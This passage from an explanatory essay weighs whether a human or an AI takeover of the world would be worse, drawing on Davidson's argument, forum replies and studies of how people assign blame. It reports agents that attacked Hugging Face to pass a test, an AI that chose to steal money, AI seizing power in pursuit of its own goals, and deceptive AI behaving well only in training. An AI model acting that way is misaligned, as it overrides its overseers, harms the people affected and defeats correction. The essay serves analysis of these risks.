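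But a human who conquered the world wouldn't be a randomly chosen one. Davidson suspects that such a person would be self-obsessed and have the "dark triad" traits of narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy. They might also be vengeful or sadistic, traits developers would try not to train into an AI. Davidson adds that a human ruler would be more likely than an AI to make enormous mistakes, though one who took advice from AI might avoid them. One reason for hope, he thinks, is that many bad people behave badly to get something, and a dictator with total security and unlimited wealth has less left to get.

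AI systems that take over aren't a random sample either. A fair comparison asks what each ruler would be like given that they had seized power, which statisticians call conditioning on the takeover. This can reverse the result. Suppose we score the values of humans and AI systems so that the average human gets 0 and lower scores are worse. Human scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation, or typical spread, of 1. AI systems have a better average score of 1, but we know much less about them, so their standard deviation is 3. If every human and AI system scoring below −2 seizes power, the humans who do so average about −2.4 and the AI systems about −3.6. The AI rulers are worse, even though AI systems are better on average, because the wider spread puts more of them far below −2.

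Davidson draws a graph of this kind and then argues that it is misleading, because whether an AI seizes power depends mainly on whether it accepts correction and respects other people's rights, and only partly on what it would do with that power. An AI could have good goals and still seize power to pursue them. In the table, a separate trait, obedience, determines who seizes power. The least obedient 2 percent of humans and the least obedient 16 percent of AI systems do so, the same shares as before. The correlation measures how closely obedience goes with good values, from 0 for no connection to 1 for a perfect one. All the figures are invented.

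| Correlation in humans | Correlation in AI | Average human who seizes power | Average AI that seizes power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −2.4 | −3.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | −1.9 | −2.7 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | −1.9 | 0.1 |

Davidson's argument depends on something like the last row, in which a human who seizes power is almost certainly a bad person, but an AI that does so may only be disobedient. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* replied that whether this holds depends on how hard alignment is. If alignment is easy, an AI that takes over may well have learned good values. If it is hard, the training that failed to make the AI obedient has probably also failed to make it kind, which is closer to the second row.

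Another reply challenged the assumption that AI starts with a better average. It argued that a deceptive AI would behave well in training whatever its goal, so we could learn nothing from its kindness there. Someone asked for evidence that the version of Claude available then would turn nasty if it believed it had taken over the world. The main critic in that exchange doubted that it would, but thought a much more powerful AI might.

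Davidson shares part of this worry. He expects developers to train future systems mostly on tasks that a computer scores automatically, which rewards getting things done and has little to do with kindness. The agents that attacked Hugging Face to pass a test fit this worry well, though investigators haven't traced their behaviour to this kind of training. Davidson suggests training an AI programmer in a simulated company, with colleagues and customers to treat well, so that its score doesn't depend only on whether the software works.

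Readers also disagreed about how strange an AI's goals would be. Davidson thinks an AI would care about things that people can at least recognise. A critic answered that trained systems often learn goals their trainers never intended, like the agent that ignored the coin. Someone else pointed out that an unintended goal needn't be alien, since people can understand wanting to go to the wrong end of a maze.

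The most serious objection was that an AI takeover is more likely to end in extinction, because hardly any competent human wants everybody dead. One commenter countered that past conquerors needed other people's cooperation, and that a Hitler who could replace anyone with an AI might have killed more than 95 percent of humanity. The critic who raised the objection replied that people mostly want things from other people, even if what they want is to see them cower, and that survivors of a tyranny still have a chance of something better. It is unclear whether AI companions would satisfy a dictator as well as real people would.

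A takeover with a higher chance of extinction can still be the less bad one, because the quality of life under each ruler also matters. Suppose extinction is worth 0 and a free life is worth 1. If an AI ruler has a 50 percent chance of killing everyone and otherwise provides lives worth 0.6, the AI takeover is worth 0.3 on average. If a human dictator has a 5 percent chance of killing everyone and otherwise provides lives worth 0.2, the human takeover is worth 0.19. A milder dictator who provides lives worth 0.4 would raise that value to 0.38, making the human takeover better than the AI one. If the dictator tortures people, the value could fall below zero.

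The scale of a dictator's ambitions also affects how the distant future might go. One reader thought a dictator would make life miserable nearby but would rarely have strong views about other galaxies, so most of the universe might turn out well. Another replied that a dictator determined to live forever would send machines to seize all the matter they could reach.

Davidson has shown that nobody should assume a human ruler would be better than an AI. His preference for the AI is much less well supported, because it depends on alignment having failed in one respect and mostly succeeded in another. It also depends on which human takes over. An elected government that ends up with too much power is less frightening than someone who steals an AI to rule the world.

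### Whom to blame when nobody wanted the deaths

A terrorist who kills everyone has committed the worst murder possible. If an AI does it for its own ends, perhaps no human wanted anyone to die, and the AI may not be the kind of thing that can deserve blame. *No One to Blame* (2026) describes AI systems as lacking consciousness, any concept of punishment and the ability to learn from sanctions. (The last is doubtful, since developers train AI partly by penalising it.)

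Philosophers call the result a responsibility gap. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) quotes Andreas Matthias's original 2004 description, that the gap arises because "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to take responsibility for them. *Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva, 2024) defines it more broadly as a mismatch between how much responsibility our theories let us assign and how much seems due. Killer robots are a common example. The commander sent the robot and the engineers built it, but none of them chose the person it shot. *Mind the Gap* (Goetze) traces such gaps partly to the designers' distance from the eventual harm and partly to large teams, in which no one person decides very much.

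Recklessness removes much of the moral difference between causing a catastrophe by accident and causing one on purpose. A drunk driver may have little control at the moment he crashes, but we blame him for getting into the car. A company that trains an AI it can't control has also made an earlier choice, and the leading developers have been warned of the danger and have issued some of the warnings themselves. Krueger dislikes the word "accident" for this reason. If someone knowingly takes a 10 percent chance of killing eight billion people, the expected toll is 800 million deaths. That seems at least as wicked as an ordinary murder, though a terrorist who wants all eight billion dead is probably worse.

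Ordinary people seem to judge similarly. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) told British and American participants about an AI that hacked bank accounts and asked them to rate each party's blame from 0 to 100. When the user had ordered the hacking, participants gave the user an average of 87 and the AI 47. When the user had only asked for money and the AI chose to steal it, they gave the AI an average of 74 and the user 50. The ratings barely changed when the AI stole as part of its own plan to gain influence.

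In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had either ignored worrying test results to beat competitors or skipped the tests. Participants blamed the developer heavily in both cases, giving a rating of about 78 points when a malicious user ordered the theft. Adding the developer lowered the blame ratings for the user but hardly changed those for the AI. People might judge mass death differently from stolen money, but these results suggest that most people blame the AI rather than concluding that nobody is to blame, and that they also blame its developers if they know the developers were careless.

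Blaming the AI is harmful if it lets the AI's makers escape responsibility. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) cites an experiment on publicised AI failures in which participants attributed more wrongness to the AI but not to the organisation, programmers or users behind it. The paper also separates blame from payment, as the law does when it makes a company pay for harm nobody intended.

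A careful developer whose AI causes a catastrophe through bad luck is a harder case. Kiener's *AI and Responsibility* argues that such a developer is still responsible in one sense. It borrows the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Nobody should blame the driver, but it would be appalling if he shrugged and drove on. The child's parents can demand an explanation, and he owes them one because he caused a kind of harm that drivers have a duty to guard against.

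By that standard, AI produces too many responsible people instead of too few. Kiener imagines a self-driving car whose software mistakes a gap in the fog for clear weather and speeds up, and whose owner has fitted tyres with poor grip. The engineer and the owner must both answer for the crash, and so must any testers and regulators who contributed to it. Kiener also holds that one person can be fully responsible without being the only one. If that is right, a terrorist's guilt doesn't reduce a company's responsibility for releasing a model with weak safeguards, and firms in a reckless race can't excuse themselves by blaming each other.

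Kiener has shown that somebody must answer for the catastrophe, but not that anybody is guilty of it. A careful developer is still morally very different from a murderer. After an extinction, there would also be nobody left for either of them to answer to.

### Which moral views make the source matter

Whether the source of a catastrophe matters depends on what we think makes an outcome bad. The table compares four views, some of which are compatible.

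| Moral view | If everyone dies | If a ruler takes over and people survive |
|---|---|---|
| Only harm to existing people counts | The source matters only if it affects how much they suffer | It matters if one ruler would treat them worse |
| All welfare counts, in any kind of mind | It matters if it affects which AI survives, if any | It matters, and the distant future may outweigh everyone alive today |
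| Humanity has a special value of its own | It hardly matters, unless a successor preserves something human | Human rule may be better, since some humans still shape the future |
| Wrongdoing makes an outcome worse in itself | Deliberate killing is worse than a blameless disaster | A cruel human may be worse than an equally harmful AI |

Only the last view makes intention matter when the effects are otherwise identical. It has some appeal, because most of us would be more horrified to learn that someone had murdered a friend than that a landslide had killed her. But the horror is mostly about the murderer. A fire brigade that can reach only one of two burning houses goes where it can save more people, even if the other fire was arson. Most of us would want the same approach if the choice were between stopping a terrorist and stopping a misaligned AI.
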